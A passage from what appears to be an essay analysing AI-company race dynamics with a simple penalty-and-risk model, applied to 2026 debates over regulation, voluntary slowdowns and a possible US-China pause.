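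This arrangement fails if even one company has *c* below 0.2. Suppose four companies have *c* = 1 and the fifth has *c* = 0.1. The fifth goes ahead whatever the others promise, and the four follow. A penalty of 6 would reduce each company's gain to 4. The four careful companies would expect a loss of 5 from going ahead, so they would hold back even if the fifth didn't. The fifth, going ahead alone, would create the full risk of 0.1. Its expected loss would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 500 = 5, which is more than 4, so it would hold back too.

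If all five had *c* = 0, only a penalty of 10 or more would stop them. With four careful companies, a penalty of 6 is enough. This supports Critch's claim that the two kinds of remedy complement each other, at least where a government can't impose a penalty of 10. Where a government can impose one, the companies' aims hardly matter, as long as none of them thinks it is making the world safer.

The model makes voluntary agreements look easier to keep than they are in one respect, because a company's gain is the same whether or not its rivals stop. A company that trained the only new AI model might gain 60 instead of 10. That is more than the expected loss of 50, so even a company with *c* = 1 would break the agreement. The companies would then need someone to enforce the agreement, as the boards do in Critch's story.

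### Who would make the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, asked in September why companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) reports the challenge approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. The question is a fair one to put to a company that says the danger is grave, and a company with a *c* above 2 would have no good answer. A company with a *c* between 0.2 and 2 does have one, because it would lose 10 by stopping alone and remove one point of risk, while a rule that bound every company would remove all of it.

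In November, Sacks called Amodei's proposed law "regulatory capture". Besides the waiting period, the plan would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training. Sacks argued that big companies could absorb the fixed costs of these requirements, but that the requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

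In the model, this objection has force when compliance costs every company the same amount, however dangerous its AI models are. Suppose that cost is 3. A start-up that would have gained 2 gives up, while a large company that would have gained 10 still gains 7. With *c* = 1, the large company's expected loss is only 5, so it keeps racing against its large rivals. The rule removes the companies that posed the least danger without stopping the race. A penalty that rose with the danger, or applied only to the most capable models, would avoid this. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

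Governments have already slowed particular companies. According to Fortune (2026), export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks. OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found the model had similar capabilities. These measures worked without changing anyone's aims. But they limited access to finished models, and a company can keep using a model for research while customers lack access to it.

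A general rule would need wider agreement. Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because competition law may treat that as collusion. Congress could pass a law, but it would also have to decide whether to stop states from making their own. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states may exceed. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (3 September 2026), published by the lead sponsors of three state laws, calls recent reports of AI agents hacking companies "a warning shot". So far these states, unlike the countries in version 1c of the Production Web, have not loosened their rules to attract companies. That may be easier for a state with a weaker AI industry than for one that depends on the industry.

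Countries are also racing each other. By slowing AI development, the US government would risk losing its lead to China. It also has a financial reason to hesitate, since Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 per cent. In the model's terms, the gain now goes to a country, and no higher authority can impose the penalty. In the September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations analysis *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin warns that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

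Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead would last, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume its research, as slowly as it could without losing.

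That is Irving's trial pause carried out by a country. It has a better chance than a pause by one of five companies because there are only two leading powers, and Shulman likewise expected a bargain among a few major powers to be enough. But China would have to believe that the pause was real. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reports that China called the September proposals a "Cold War tactic". Chinese officials who suspect a trick will assume that American research is continuing, and they would be right about Anthropic's six-week delay.
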